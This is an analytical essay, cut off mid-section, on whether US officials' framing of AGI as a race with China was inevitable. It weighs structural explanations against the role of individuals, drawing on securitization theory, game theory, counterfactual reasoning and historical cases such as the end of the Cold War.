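# Was Washington's framing of AGI as a race with China inevitable?

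## What is the rivalry frame, and what exactly needs explaining?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses them. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are trying to build AGI. Between 2017 and 2026, US officials came to describe that effort mainly as a race against China, and only secondarily as a danger both countries share. Observers disagree about why. Some think two great powers that distrust each other would have come to see AGI as a race no matter who held the relevant posts. Others think particular company leaders, advisers and researchers persuaded Washington to see it that way, and that different people, or the same people with a different message, could have persuaded it to see AGI differently.

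### Two frames

A frame describes an issue in a way that settles in advance what the problem is, who is causing it and what would count as a solution. The rivalry frame describes AGI as a contest that the United States must win against China. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by describing the country as being in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that summer complained that this sentence had made things very difficult for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

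The shared-threat frame describes AGI as a danger to all countries that calls for joint restraint or oversight. Senator Bernie Sanders used it in spring 2026, when he appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote on X that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting "any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Bessent treated safety as another contest for the United States to win, without denying that AI should be safe. The same speech can therefore use both frames, and the question is why the rivalry frame usually came first.

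Political scientists use the term securitization for presenting an issue, such as rivalry with another country, as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in 1998. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applies it to a Washington Post op-ed by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman asked for massive investment in AI infrastructure through public-private partnerships, and used a "we" that seemed to include both himself and the country. Werner adds that securitization succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it as legitimate. A history of the race framing therefore has to explain why officials were ready to believe it, as well as who promoted it.

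### From 2017 to 2026

Most of the events below appear in Transformer's account. Paul Triolo's 2025 essay for The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, covers the Bletchley meeting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) covers the extinction statement, the H200 sales and Trump's September 2026 remarks.

- 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
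- 2021: The National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, urges more AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, a month before OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- May 2023: AI researchers and company leaders sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
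- November 2023: Britain brings governments and companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the safety of the most capable models.
- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the survival of the free world depends on beating China to superintelligence.
- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, puts a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI first among the recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*.
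- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI on the day that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
- December 2025: The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.
- Spring 2026: The Wall Street Journal reports that the two governments are considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading for the United States.
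- September 2026: Leaders of the main US AI companies call for a slowdown, and Trump proclaims "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Language, AGI content and policy

"Washington's race framing" can refer to the language of a race with China, to the belief that whoever gets to AGI first gains lasting dominance, or to the policies of chip controls, deregulation and limits on cooperation.

The AGI content is the least familiar of these and the most demanding. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take it apart carefully, although they reject it. By their definition a country races to AGI when its decisions about advanced AI are driven primarily by the aim of getting there before anyone else. Two priorities follow. The country should avoid slowing itself down, whether by regulation or by voluntary restraint, and it should try to slow its competitors. Behind this they find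 four assumptions:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Sole control of AGI gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, which in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition means enough of a lead "to achieve complete world domination".
- A nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gains that advantage.
- Some other country is already racing, or probably will.

People can drop one of these assumptions and still talk about a race, as members of the second Trump administration did. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", Transformer reports. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, still spoke of winning the AI race, but he meant getting the world to run on American rather than Chinese technology. A country wins that race by selling as much hardware and software as it can, and there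 is no point beyond which the loser is helpless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not count this as an AGI race, because they say a race needs a defined end state, which competition over GDP, for example, lacks.

The two versions also lead to different policies. Selling China the chips that AGI requires looks reckless if the first country to AGI can dominate the rest, but refusing to sell them starts to look like a mistake if the prize is market share. Rendall and colleagues take the sales of H200 chips to China as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved like a competitor in a race, whatever its leaders have said.

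At other times the levels have coincided, with the language of a race, the goal of AGI and concrete measures in a single recommendation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose 12 members approved their report unanimously, recommended that Congress fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI companies and a top-priority rating from the secretary of defense.

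Whether the framing was inevitable depends heavily on which level of it is meant. It is very hard to imagine Washington not talking about competition with China at all, since China had announced its ambitions in AI in 2017 and the two countries were already in a trade dispute. Talk of a race to AGI for lasting dominance required much more, because officials also had to accept all four of the assumptions above, each of which is open to dispute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that race talk was 95 percent likely whoever was in charge, that such talk had a 50 percent chance of taking on the AGI content, and that officials who accepted that content had a two-in-three chance of choosing strict chip controls. The chance of all three would then be about 32 percent, so proving that race talk was nearly inevitable would show very little about the whole package.

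Comparison between countries points the same way. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) applies securitization theory to the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that all three tend to treat AI as a security matter. How each government responds depends on its institutions. Because of its market-liberal outlook, the United States treats threats as risks to assess and mitigate, while the Chinese state treats them as challenges to social stability and national development. This is fair support for the view that AI would have become a security issue in Washington under almost anyone, but treating AI as a security issue does not by itself mean framing it as a race to AGI.

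### The structural answer and its rival

The structural explanation starts with the absence of any authority above states. Neither government can be sure what the other is building, and AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft. The result is what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which whatever one state does to make itself safer makes the other feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility of world domination through superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma. Maurizio Tinnirello, whom they cite, applied offensive realism to AI in 2019. Offensive realists hold that states seek as much power as they can get because no one else will rescue them.

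Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the logic into a simple game. Two countries each decide whether to race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. (The numbers only show the order of preference.) Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, 4 against 3 or 2 against 0, so both countries race and both end up worse off than if neither had. According to the strongest form of the structural answer, replacing the president, the national security adviser or the head of OpenAI would not change these payoffs, and if the people who promoted the race had kept quiet, others would have noticed the same incentives and made the same case.

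But these payoffs depend on what a government already believes. It scores being left behind as 0 only if it believes that AGI would give its rival something close to domination. It prefers both sides racing to holding back alone only if it fears defeat more than the accidents that a race makes more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there is no case for racing once governments clearly see those accidents, which include war and the loss of human control over AI. The game thus explains why officials who accept the AGI content would act on it, but not how they came to accept it. The explanation by agency is most useful for that question. Agency here means the capacity of particular people to bring about an outcome that others in their place would not have.

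Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, comes closest to holding that view in full. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that the story of the United States and China racing each other to dominate the world started out as "a fiction" and in important respects still is one. He argues that no country can race alone, and he finds the strong version of the story almost exclusively in the West, where many of the people repeating it stand to gain investment or lighter regulation. He does see a race to AGI, but among mostly American companies. Transformer's article, which draws on a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, gives evidence from China. The country's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing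 power, as a state drive for AGI would require. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they are pursuing AGI, and public documents are a limited guide to what a secretive government intends.

Triolo offers a different list of promoters. In The Cairo Review, he traces the chip controls to two ideas. One is compute governance, the proposal to steer AI development by controlling access to the chips it needs. The other is the search for "choke point" technologies that a rival cannot do without, which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and several think tanks took up. Triolo dates the decisive turn to 2021 and 2022, when a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to China. He also notes that Bostrom had raised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage years earlier, in a discussion of open and closed AI development that was not about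 great-power competition. If Triolo is right, the belief that drives the game above existed before anyone connected it to China, and that connection might never have been made.

People had warned about the race framing before it took hold. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in November 2017, separated the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. The dangers it identified included cut corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. It also explored other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared a best-paper award at a leading conference on AI ethics, so specialists could have heard the warning. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and favors strict chip controls, said in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Experts writing for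 a Cambridge project repeated the point in 2026 and stressed that the race framing could make itself true, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. These warnings show that an alternative was available, though it is much less clear whether it ever had a chance of winning.

Whether the frame was accurate is also a separate question from whether it was avoidable. If China was not racing, the frame was wrong, but Washington might have adopted it anyway, because security dilemmas arise from fear of what a rival could do. Even an accurate frame would not have been inevitable, since governments often ignore real threats.

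Few of these writers defend either answer without qualification. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, disputes the idea of a finish line with a permanent prize but still calls the competition real. Werner denies that the race is inevitable but describes competition with China as practically the only argument that wins government resources from both parties, which is a structural claim. Rendall and colleagues reason in terms of the security dilemma but urge the United States to avoid provoking a race, advice that would be pointless if structure determined everything. The framing may even have been overdetermined, with both causes present and each sufficient without the other.

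The origin of the Manhattan Project recommendation shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea himself. He had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to tell them when it had pulled ahead. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken agreed that there were risks, and said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". A believer in agency can point to a named person who made a proposal that the other eleven commissioners might never have made. A realist can answer that Kuiken was reasoning as the security dilemma predicts, and that another commissioner would have made the same proposal within a year or two.

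## What would it take to show that an outcome was inevitable?

Any claim about what the commission would have done without Michael Kuiken is a counterfactual, a claim about something that never happened. Over the past fifty years, philosophers and political scientists have learned a fair amount about how to tell sound counterfactuals from convenient ones.

Strictly speaking, hardly anything in politics is inevitable, since a war or a financial crisis could always have intervened. It is more useful to call an outcome inevitable if it would very probably have happened no matter which of the realistic contenders held the relevant posts and which of their realistic options they chose. This definition takes the rivalry between the United States and China as given and varies only the people and their choices.

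### Overdetermination and its lookalikes

In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis based his theory on the idea that causes make a difference. He defined one event as depending on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Most causes pass this test, but a few fail it because something else would have produced the same effect. Arguments about inevitability are usually about those few.

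Suppose two assassins shoot a dictator at the same moment and both bullets hit the heart. The dictator would still have died if either assassin had held fire, but would have lived if both had. An outcome is overdetermined, in the exact sense, when two or more causes all occur, each is sufficient in the circumstances, and each runs its full course. Removing any one of them leaves the outcome in place, but removing all of them prevents it. Lewis set such cases aside as "useless as test cases because I lack firm naive opinions about them". His caution applies to history too, because if two causes overdetermined the race frame, there may be no fact worth disputing about which of them really produced it.

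Preemption looks almost the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) retells the standard example, in which the two assassins agree that one or the other will shoot. Both take aim. A fires, and B, the backup, sees A pull the trigger and does not shoot. The dictator would have died without A, just as before, but only A is a cause. Lewis explains why by tracing the steps. The death depended on A's bullet being in the air, because by then B had given up, and the bullet depended on A's taking aim. No such chain connects B to the death.

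Overdetermination leaves evidence of two complete causal processes, while preemption leaves evidence of one complete process and another that stopped early or hardly began. So a record in which a single group did all the persuading does not prove that the group was necessary. Others may have held back because they saw that it was already persuading Washington.

If a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at once, the soldiers advance because they are obeying the major, the senior officer. They would still have advanced if either had been silent. They would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Lewis used this case to support a later version of his theory, which asks what happens when a cause is altered slightly as well as what happens when it is absent. The same test suits political advice. When many advisers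 give an official the same message, it may be more revealing to ask which of them could have changed the policy by saying something different than which could have changed it by staying silent.

With joint causes, by contrast, each cause is necessary and none is enough alone. A match lights only if it is struck and there is oxygen in the room. Showing that there would have been no race frame without great-power rivalry therefore proves only that rivalry was necessary, though people who defend the structural explanation sometimes treat it as settling the matter. The frame could also have required some particular person's argument.

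High probability is also different from overdetermination. A single cause can make an outcome 95 percent likely with no backup, so that the outcome would not happen without that cause. An overdetermined outcome may have been very unlikely beforehand, since both assassins could have missed their trains. Overdetermination therefore shows only that no single cause was needed. To show that the outcome was inevitable, one must also show that enough of the causes would have been present no matter who was in charge.

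Lewis extended his definition to cases involving chance, which include most claims about influence in Washington. In this broader sense, one event depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bomb wired to a Geiger counter, with a dial that sets how many clicks will trigger it. Someone who turns the dial to a more sensitive setting has helped to cause the explosion, even though the bomb might have gone off anyway.

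Timing also complicates the question. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined rain in December that delays a forest fire from January to February. Most people would say that the rain caused the delay but not the fire. By the same reasoning, someone who brought the race frame to Washington two years early caused it to arrive sooner but didn't cause it to exist. That could still matter, because governments can sign many contracts and adopt many rules in two years.

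### Arguing about what did not happen

Fearon (1991) argued in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that without experiments, there are only two ways to support the claim that one thing caused another. Researchers can look for real cases in which the suspected cause was missing and see whether the effect was missing too. Or they can imagine the original case without the cause and argue about what would have followed.

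Fearon uses degrees of freedom, the number of cases minus the number of suspected causes minus one, to explain why the second method is often unavoidable. If the count is negative, researchers cannot draw legitimate causal conclusions. Washington's adoption of the race frame is one case, so with four suspected causes (such as rivalry, company lobbying, advisers and safety advocates), the count is 1 − 4 − 1, or −4. Comparing the United States with the European Union and China adds cases, but the three differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute the outcome to any one difference.

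According to Fearon, an imagined case gets its credibility from general principles that have support from elsewhere and from historical facts about the situation. His main example is the First World War, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera blamed on a "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders that whoever struck first would have an enormous advantage. Van Evera reasoned that if leaders in the summer of 1914 had understood how strong defenders really were, they would have felt less pressure to mobilize first and could have sent their armies to their own trenches instead of across borders. Austria's quarrel with Serbia would then probably have stayed small. Scott Sagan replied that Van Evera had ignored the drawbacks of the alternative, because powers with purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, and smaller wars might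 have become more likely. The exchange did not settle the matter, but it clarified the disagreement. Anyone who imagines a Washington without the race frame should likewise say what would have replaced it and what problems that would have caused.

It is harder to show that one cause mattered more than another. Fearon says this requires at least two imagined cases, one with the first cause but not the second and one with the second but not the first. John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons were not needed to keep the peace after 1945, because memories of World War II and satisfaction with the postwar order would have prevented another war. Fearon objects that Mueller did not explicitly ask what would have happened with nuclear weapons but without those other conditions, so he could not say which mattered more. People who call the race frame structural usually make the same omission. They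 imagine the same rivalry with different people in charge, but rarely imagine the same people in a world where the United States and China got along.

Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed several criteria for judging imagined cases. The best known is the minimal-rewrite rule, which is to change as few well-established historical facts as possible. Supposing that Kuiken had been ill that week requires a much smaller rewrite than supposing that nobody in Congress had distrusted China. The second would also mean undoing the trade dispute and much else, and with so much changed, almost anything could follow.

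The rule resembles Lewis's own account of counterfactuals, which compares the actual world with the most similar world in which the supposition holds. Lewis also kept the past fixed until just before the change. By this standard, the proper comparison keeps the same twelve commission members and supposes only that Kuiken did not propose the program. It would be a mistake to reason backward from the missing proposal to a less hawkish commission, and then conclude that nobody else would have proposed the program either.

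Both rules have a bias, however. A small change made at the last moment leaves the earlier momentum in place, so it tends to make individuals look replaceable. An earlier change gives events more room to go differently, but the imagined history becomes harder to defend with each year it covers. It is sensible to try both and to distrust a verdict that depends entirely on the date of the change.

Counterfactuals can also be used to examine whether the rivalry itself was inevitable. Tetlock and two colleagues considered this question in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (War on the Rocks, 2021). They quoted James Steinberg, a former deputy secretary of state, who had written that policymakers in both parties were "virtually unanimous" that relations had taken a dramatic turn for the worse. Wide agreement that something happened easily turns into a feeling that it had to happen.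 If relations could have gone better in the 2010s, then some of what looks structural by 2022 resulted from earlier choices. In that case, the race framing could have been close to inevitable given the rivalry, but not inevitable ten years earlier.

People's motives are another reason to be careful with claims about inevitability. Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers, observes that leaders use counterfactuals to defend their policies, by describing the disasters any other choice would have caused, and to distance themselves from policies that failed. An official who imposed chip controls has a reason to believe that anyone would have done so, while a campaigner who opposed them has a reason to believe that a few people were to blame.

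A counterfactual can be true and still prove little. Pascal suggested that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen for her and Western history would have gone differently. Fearon asks whether this makes the gene for her nose a cause of the First World War. Most people would say it doesn't. The history of AI policy has many similar chance events, such as a dinner that someone might have missed or an essay that might never have found readers. A cause is worth naming when we can trace a route from it to the outcome and have some general reason to expect causes of that kind to have effects of that kind.

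### The action and the actor

In 1967, the political scientist Fred Greenstein distinguished action dispensability, which is whether the outcome would have been the same without a particular action, from actor dispensability, which is whether someone else in the same position would have acted the same way. The commission might not have recommended an AGI program unless one of its members had proposed it, which would make Kuiken's proposal indispensable. Kuiken would still have been dispensable if another commissioner was ready to propose it. Biographers tend to prove that an action mattered and then assume that the person did too. Structural theorists tend to make the opposite mistake of concluding that an action made no difference because anyone would have taken it.

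Greenstein thought individuals have more effect when their environment can be restructured, when they hold a strategic position in it, and when they have unusual skill. He also warned that it is circular to cite a person's influence on a situation as evidence that the situation was open to influence. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as divided opinion among officials or a decision that passed by a narrow margin.

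Historical institutionalists, who study how early decisions shape later ones, call the moments when a situation is unusually open "critical junctures." *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) describes them as brief phases of flux between long periods of stability, when people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Those choices close off alternatives and create institutions that then reinforce themselves. For example, a new agency hires staff and gains allies in Congress, which makes the original decision harder to reverse.

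By their account, a moment counts as a juncture if change was a real possibility, even if things then settled back to how they were. A search for junctures in AI policy therefore has to include the times when policy nearly changed, as well as the dates on which something visibly happened. The same period can also be a juncture for one institution and not for another. For example, the release of ChatGPT may have made officials' beliefs about AGI open to change without changing the committees that dealt with China.

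A crisis can narrow the range of choice. An article on the political science site Good Authority illustrates this with an example from the late scholar Robert Jervis, in which everyone in a burning room runs for the door, whatever their personality. Personality also matters little in routine business, where leaders are interchangeable. According to the article, individuals have influence in the wide range of situations between these extremes, where several courses of action are reasonable. Describing AI as an emergency may therefore make officials feel that they have no choice when they have several.

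### Three checks

Three checks follow from all this, and they apply equally to company leaders, security advisers and safety advocates.

**Was the other choice open at the time?** An alternative was open only if the person knew of it, had the authority to choose it, and could have kept to it for long enough to make a difference. Fearon's discussion of Brazil, where the army overthrew President João Goulart in 1964, shows what evidence this takes. Alfred Stepan argued that economic and social conditions made a coup possible, but that Goulart's own decisions brought it about. Goulart proposed sweeping reforms and looked to the left for support, and so lost allies in the middle class and the military. Twelve days after he proposed the reforms, there was still no coalition strong enough to remove him. Then sailors mutinied, and his leniency toward them united senior officers behind a coup. Stepan's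 evidence that the officers had been divided is the kind this check requires. But Fearon points out that Stepan did not show that Goulart could have stayed in power without making those decisions. If no civilian could have governed Brazil for long, the underlying conditions deserve more of the blame.

**Would someone else have filled the role?** This question tests for substitution, in which another person or group does what the absent one would have done. A substitute needs the same aim and comparable access, and must act before the opportunity passes. In another of the philosophers' examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's hits first, but Billy's is already in the air and would have broken the bottle a moment later. Billy is a convincing substitute because anyone can see his rock. In politics, a claim that "someone would have" done a thing is convincing to the extent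 that the people making it can name the substitute and show evidence that the substitute was already acting.

**Which level of the outcome would have changed?** A different choice might have changed the race language, the belief that AGI would bring lasting dominance, or the policies, without necessarily changing all three. A man who eats dinner before swallowing poison dies more slowly than he would have on an empty stomach. The dinner didn't cause his death, but it made the death slower. Similarly, someone who influenced only the wording or severity of a policy helped shape it but didn't cause its adoption.

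Under these checks, anyone who claims that individuals mattered has to show a real alternative, and anyone who claims they did not has to identify the substitutes or explain why every alternative was closed.

### An invented example

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the groups cannot be checked in isolation. Suppose there were four routes by which Washington could have come to see AGI as a race with China. A coalition of officials and legislators worried about China had a 0.8 chance of producing this view by itself. Company lobbying had a 0.5 chance, national security advisers 0.5 and safety advocates 0.2. Suppose also that the routes were independent of one another.

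Washington avoids the frame only if all four routes fail. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.04, so the probability of the frame is 0.96. Without lobbying, the chance that the other three all fail is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.08. The probability of the frame falls only to 0.92, so lobbying seems to have made almost no difference.

But suppose that lobbying also turned the China coalition toward AGI. Without the companies, its members would have kept worrying about telecommunications equipment and stolen designs, and their own chance of arriving at the AGI frame would have been 0.3. The chance that every route fails is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.28, so the probability of the frame drops to 0.72.

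The opposite kind of dependence is also possible. Suppose advisers would have noticed that the companies weren't lobbying and worked harder to compensate, raising their own chance from 0.5 to 0.75. The frame would then have a probability of 0.96 without lobbying, the same as with it, which makes this a case of perfect substitution.

| Invented scenario | Probability of the frame |
|---|---|
| All four routes | 0.96 |
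| No safety advocates, others unaffected | 0.95 |
| No lobbying, others unaffected | 0.92 |
| No advisers, others unaffected | 0.92 |
| No China coalition, others unaffected | 0.80 |
| No lobbying, and the coalition's chance falls to 0.3 | 0.72 |
| No lobbying, and the advisers' chance rises to 0.75 | 0.96 |

The verdict depends on assuming that the causes were independent. Under that assumption, removing any one of them leaves the probability of the race frame at 0.80 or higher, and most people would be willing to call that close to inevitable. But if lobbying had shaped the coalition, removing lobbying would have raised the chance of avoiding the frame from 4 percent to 28 percent. The assumption matters even more if advisers and advocates are also removed, because the coalition alone then gives the frame a probability of 0.8 if it was independent of the companies, but only 0.3 if it depended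 on them.

The case for inevitability is also weaker if the routes share a precondition. Suppose that none of the four could have worked unless officials believed AGI was near, that the chance of their believing it was 0.75, and that the original figures apply only if they did. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 0.96, which is again 0.72.

Nobody can measure probabilities like these for a single historical event, but the example shows which facts to look for. Whether groups came to the race frame separately matters more than how many favored it. Dates, letters, staff moves, and who quoted whom all help to establish whether they did.

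### Do leaders matter?

Political scientists have long been reluctant to explain events by individuals. *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (Byman and Pollack, 2001) lists their reasons. Some scholars think that the international system, domestic politics and institutions outweigh any one leader's influence. Others accept that individuals sometimes matter but consider them too varied to support general conclusions. Byman and Pollack reply that their colleagues underestimate what they can study and are arrogant to rule out studying individuals.

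Ordinary changes of leader can't easily test this, because events affect who holds power. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites evidence that coups are less likely when economic growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win reelection in a recession. If growth picks up under a new president, the change of president may have contributed little to it.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this by studying national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of these deaths had no obvious connection to the state of the economy. For each of the 57 deaths, they compared the country's growth before and after, and tested whether the changes were larger than normal ups and downs would produce. They counted changes in either direction, since a death may remove a good leader or a bad one.

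The shifts were too large to be chance. A difference of one standard deviation in the quality of leaders, roughly the gap between an average leader and a clearly good one, changed growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over a decade, that makes an economy about 16 percent larger. Leaders also seemed to affect policy, especially monetary policy. The effects were strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. Jones and Olken found no significant effect in democracies, but only 22 of the deaths occurred in them, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

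This is good evidence against the view that leaders never matter, and it modestly supports the structural explanation for the United States. I wouldn't take it much further, because even a powerful leader can barely steer economic growth, whereas a president can use a single speech to change how the government describes a technology. The study shows that leaders matter on average, but not which of them did. It also concerns heads of government, and nobody has a comparable set of sudden deaths among national security advisers or chief executives.

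Jervis was somewhat skeptical of the newer research on leaders in his 2013 review, *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* A leader's effect is difficult to establish because nobody can rerun the same situation with a different leader. A new leader usually takes over in new circumstances. Parties and voters may also have picked that leader because their own views had already changed, in which case that earlier change caused both the change of leader and the change of policy. This problem is worse for advisers, whom presidents choose largely because they agree with them.

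### Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader in March 1985. Within six years it had cut its forces, given up control of its allies in Eastern Europe and accepted a united Germany inside NATO. Many scholars attributed these changes to the "new thinking" of Gorbachev and his advisers, who had come to believe that security did not require confrontation with the West.

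Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), disagreed. Using recently released sources, they argued that material pressure had influenced Soviet policy far more than scholars had thought. The Soviet economy was slowing under a heavy burden of military spending. Western companies had begun to spread production and research across many countries, and the Soviet Union, shut out of these networks, was falling further behind in technology. They wrote that political leaders broadly agreed on the need to shrink the military and reduce the cost of empire. If they are right, a different general secretary would have faced the same economic pressures and reached much the same conclusion.

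In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), English faulted them for putting material causes first and leaving out the new thinkers' influence. He argued that economic decline did not determine how the Soviet Union would respond. The country had lived with poor growth for years, and a leader with more traditional views could have chosen to hold on.

The two sides accepted more of each other's evidence than the tone of the debate suggests. English did not need to deny that the Soviet economy was in trouble, and Brooks and Wohlforth did not deny that Gorbachev's circle had new ideas. They disagreed about whether those ideas had an independent influence or were mostly a response to decline. Both sides also regarded the views of Soviet hard-liners as important evidence, because hard-liners were the most likely to have led in Gorbachev's place. *From Old Thinking to New Thinking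 in Qualitative Research* (2002), Brooks and Wohlforth's reply to English, addresses hard-line alternatives to retrenchment. The material explanation is much stronger if the hard-liners privately agreed that cuts were unavoidable, and English's is much stronger if they had a workable plan for avoiding them.

The succession resembles Jones and Olken's experiment on a small scale. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Yuri Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. The economy was in much the same condition just before and just after Chernenko's death, yet policy soon changed dramatically, which supports English's argument. But the death determined only when a successor took over. The Politburo chose the successor, and its members may have picked a younger man inclined to reform because they could see that the country was in decline.

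Much of the disagreement shrinks once the general outcome is separated from its specifics. Brooks and Wohlforth are most persuasive about retrenchment in general, which many Soviet leaders might have attempted in some form by the 1990s. They are less persuasive about its speed. They are also less persuasive about the decision not to use force when governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, because an empire that needs to save money can still send in troops.

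Brooks and Wohlforth also complained that scholars had built dozens of complex models of the influence of ideas, but only a few bare-bones accounts of the economic constraints that Soviet leaders faced. Writing on the AI race could be distorted in the same way, because op-eds and speeches by well-known people are easy to collect, while the ordinary pressures on a congressional staffer or a Commerce Department official leave much less to quote.

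## Which forces were pushing towards a rivalry frame whoever was in charge?

The pressures on staffers and officials may leave little to quote, but they do leave votes, statutes, hearings and budgets. The structural explanation draws on that record. It has four premises and a conclusion:

- No authority stands above states, so each of them fears a rival's gains.
- AI has military uses, so a lead in AI is a gain in power.
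- By about 2018, Republicans and Democrats agreed that China was the country's main rival.
- Congress and federal agencies rewarded proposals that mentioned China.
- Therefore, once officials took AGI seriously, they would treat it as part of the contest with China.

Any two great powers have reason to fear each other and to want better weapons. That can't explain why Washington focused on China, or why it did so in the late 2010s. The argument that Washington was pushed towards a rivalry frame whoever was in charge therefore depends heavily on the politics of Congress.

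### Fear of a rival's gains

The chip trade is probably the clearest example of the security dilemma. The Biden administration restricted chip sales in October 2022, citing national security, and China responded by investing in its own alternatives. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese countermeasures each lead to more of the other. By 2026 both governments were wary of the trade. After Washington allowed sales of H200 chips, the Chinese government made its companies seek approval before buying them, and Graylin cites remarks suggesting that sales were still at zero that spring.

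But the absence of a world government doesn't determine which countries a state fears. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in the 1990s that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. Similarly, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, yet Washington doesn't frame AGI as a race with Britain. Rivalry also doesn't rule out restraint. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race*, a paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on hotlines and arms control at the height of the Cold War.

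Talk of a race can also create the fear that is supposed to explain it. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma, in which each country's spending looks like hostile intent to the other. Xiao thinks the metaphor leads policymakers to interpret even precautions as offensive moves. If they are right, the security dilemma is partly a result of the race frame and can't be its whole cause.

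Graylin raises a different objection, that countries choose between racing and holding back repeatedly. In the game above, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose the two countries choose again every year, can see what the other did, and value each year's payoff at a fraction *d* of the previous year's. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*), to each country. A country that breaks the truce gets 4 once, then 2 a year because its rival starts racing too, for a total of 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is worth more whenever *d* is above one-half. At *d* = 0.9, for example, restraint is worth 30 and breaking the truce is worth 22.

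Graylin goes too far in calling tit-for-tat the mathematically optimal strategy here. Repeated games can also settle into permanent racing, and a government can't easily see what its rival's laboratories are doing. Still, the calculation shows why beliefs about AGI matter. If a government believes that the first country to AGI will dominate forever, it expects no later round in which to retaliate. The weight it gives the future, *d*, falls to nearly zero, and racing becomes the better choice again. Fear of a rival turns into a race to AGI only when a government holds that belief.

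### Military uses

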